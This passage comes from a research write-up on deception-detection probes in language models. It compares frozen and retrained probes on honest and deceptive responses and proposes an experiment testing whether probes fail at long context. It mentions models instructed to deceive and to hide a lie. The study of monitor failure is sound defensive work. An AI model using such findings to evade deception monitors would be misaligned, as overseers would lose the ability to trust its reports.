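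Retraining a probe can also mislead. Jayabahu gave 14 instructions for dealing with rivals to Llama 3.1 8B and trained a new probe on the ally conversations for each instruction. On the rival conversations, these probes' AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a probe trained once and then frozen stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. In the most extreme case, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same conversations, although both had been perfect on the ally conversations.

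A frozen probe can do worse than a retrained one. When Jayabahu moved a frozen probe from the stated bit to the inferred bit in Gemma 2 9B, it scored as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000. Using both kinds makes it possible to tell a change in the model's vectors from a change in the probe. The retrained probe should be trained on honest and deceptive contexts together, so that it can't succeed by tracking the expected answer instead of the truth.

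### An experiment that could decide

The causes could be separated by changing length, depth and mixing while keeping the labelled texts the same:

1. Collect honest and deceptive responses with the same instructions and format in both classes, so that neither reveals the label. Check that the model knows the relevant facts.
2. Put harmless padding before each response, for example 0, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. Padding placed afterwards would leave the response's own vectors unchanged because of the causal mask. Use several kinds of padding, since its content can turn the truth direction.
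3. At every layer and length, measure the difference between the class averages and the spread within each class. Also measure the effective rank of the example matrix and of the token matrix, leaving out the first token and scaling the other vectors to equal length.
4. Test a frozen linear probe, a retrained linear probe and a retrained nonlinear probe on held-out responses.
5. Make attention sharper or flatter by multiplying its scores by a constant, then repeat the measurements and retrain the probes.

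The last step matters because longer texts and deeper layers differ from shorter texts and earlier layers in many ways besides the amount of averaging. Suppose the frozen probe's AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.56 at 100,000 tokens. If a retrained linear probe still scores 0.91, the direction has moved and collapse is not the cause. Over-mixing becomes the best explanation if all three probes fail, the classes have converged relative to their spread, and sharpening attention restores the probes' accuracy on the same texts. If the rank of the token matrix falls but the probes keep working, the collapse does not harm them.

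With 500 held-out responses in each class, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.01, so the experiment could detect fairly small declines. Altering attention in step 5 may prevent the model from processing the text correctly, so researchers would have to confirm that it still answers the questions correctly and predicts ordinary text about as well as before.

Another way to alter rank is to remove the massive activation, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did. This raises the token matrix's entropy but also removes the attention sinks, so it would not isolate the effect of rank without the measurements in step 3.

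*Force without transmission* (2026) deliberately causes collapse, defined as the last layer's rank falling below 1.5, during the training of small language models with 12 or 24 layers. The researchers saved each collapsed network and started every treatment from the same saved copy. This would be a good way to compare probes before collapse, after it and after recovery. But the models have only 9 to 11 million parameters and a context of 256 tokens, so they have probably learned too few facts for a useful truth probe, and the study does not use truth labels.

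No published study appears to have run the whole experiment with truth or deception labels. The closest is probably Nyoma's comparison of token-matrix rank for lies and honest answers, but Nyoma did not alter attention or retrain probes at different lengths. In the bluffing game, an instruction to hide the lie raised the rank further, but it also made the prompt longer, so the cause is unclear.

Adarsh and colleagues came closer to examining the geometry because they tracked the same statements through every layer, with and without context. But they did not measure rank, and their passages were short.
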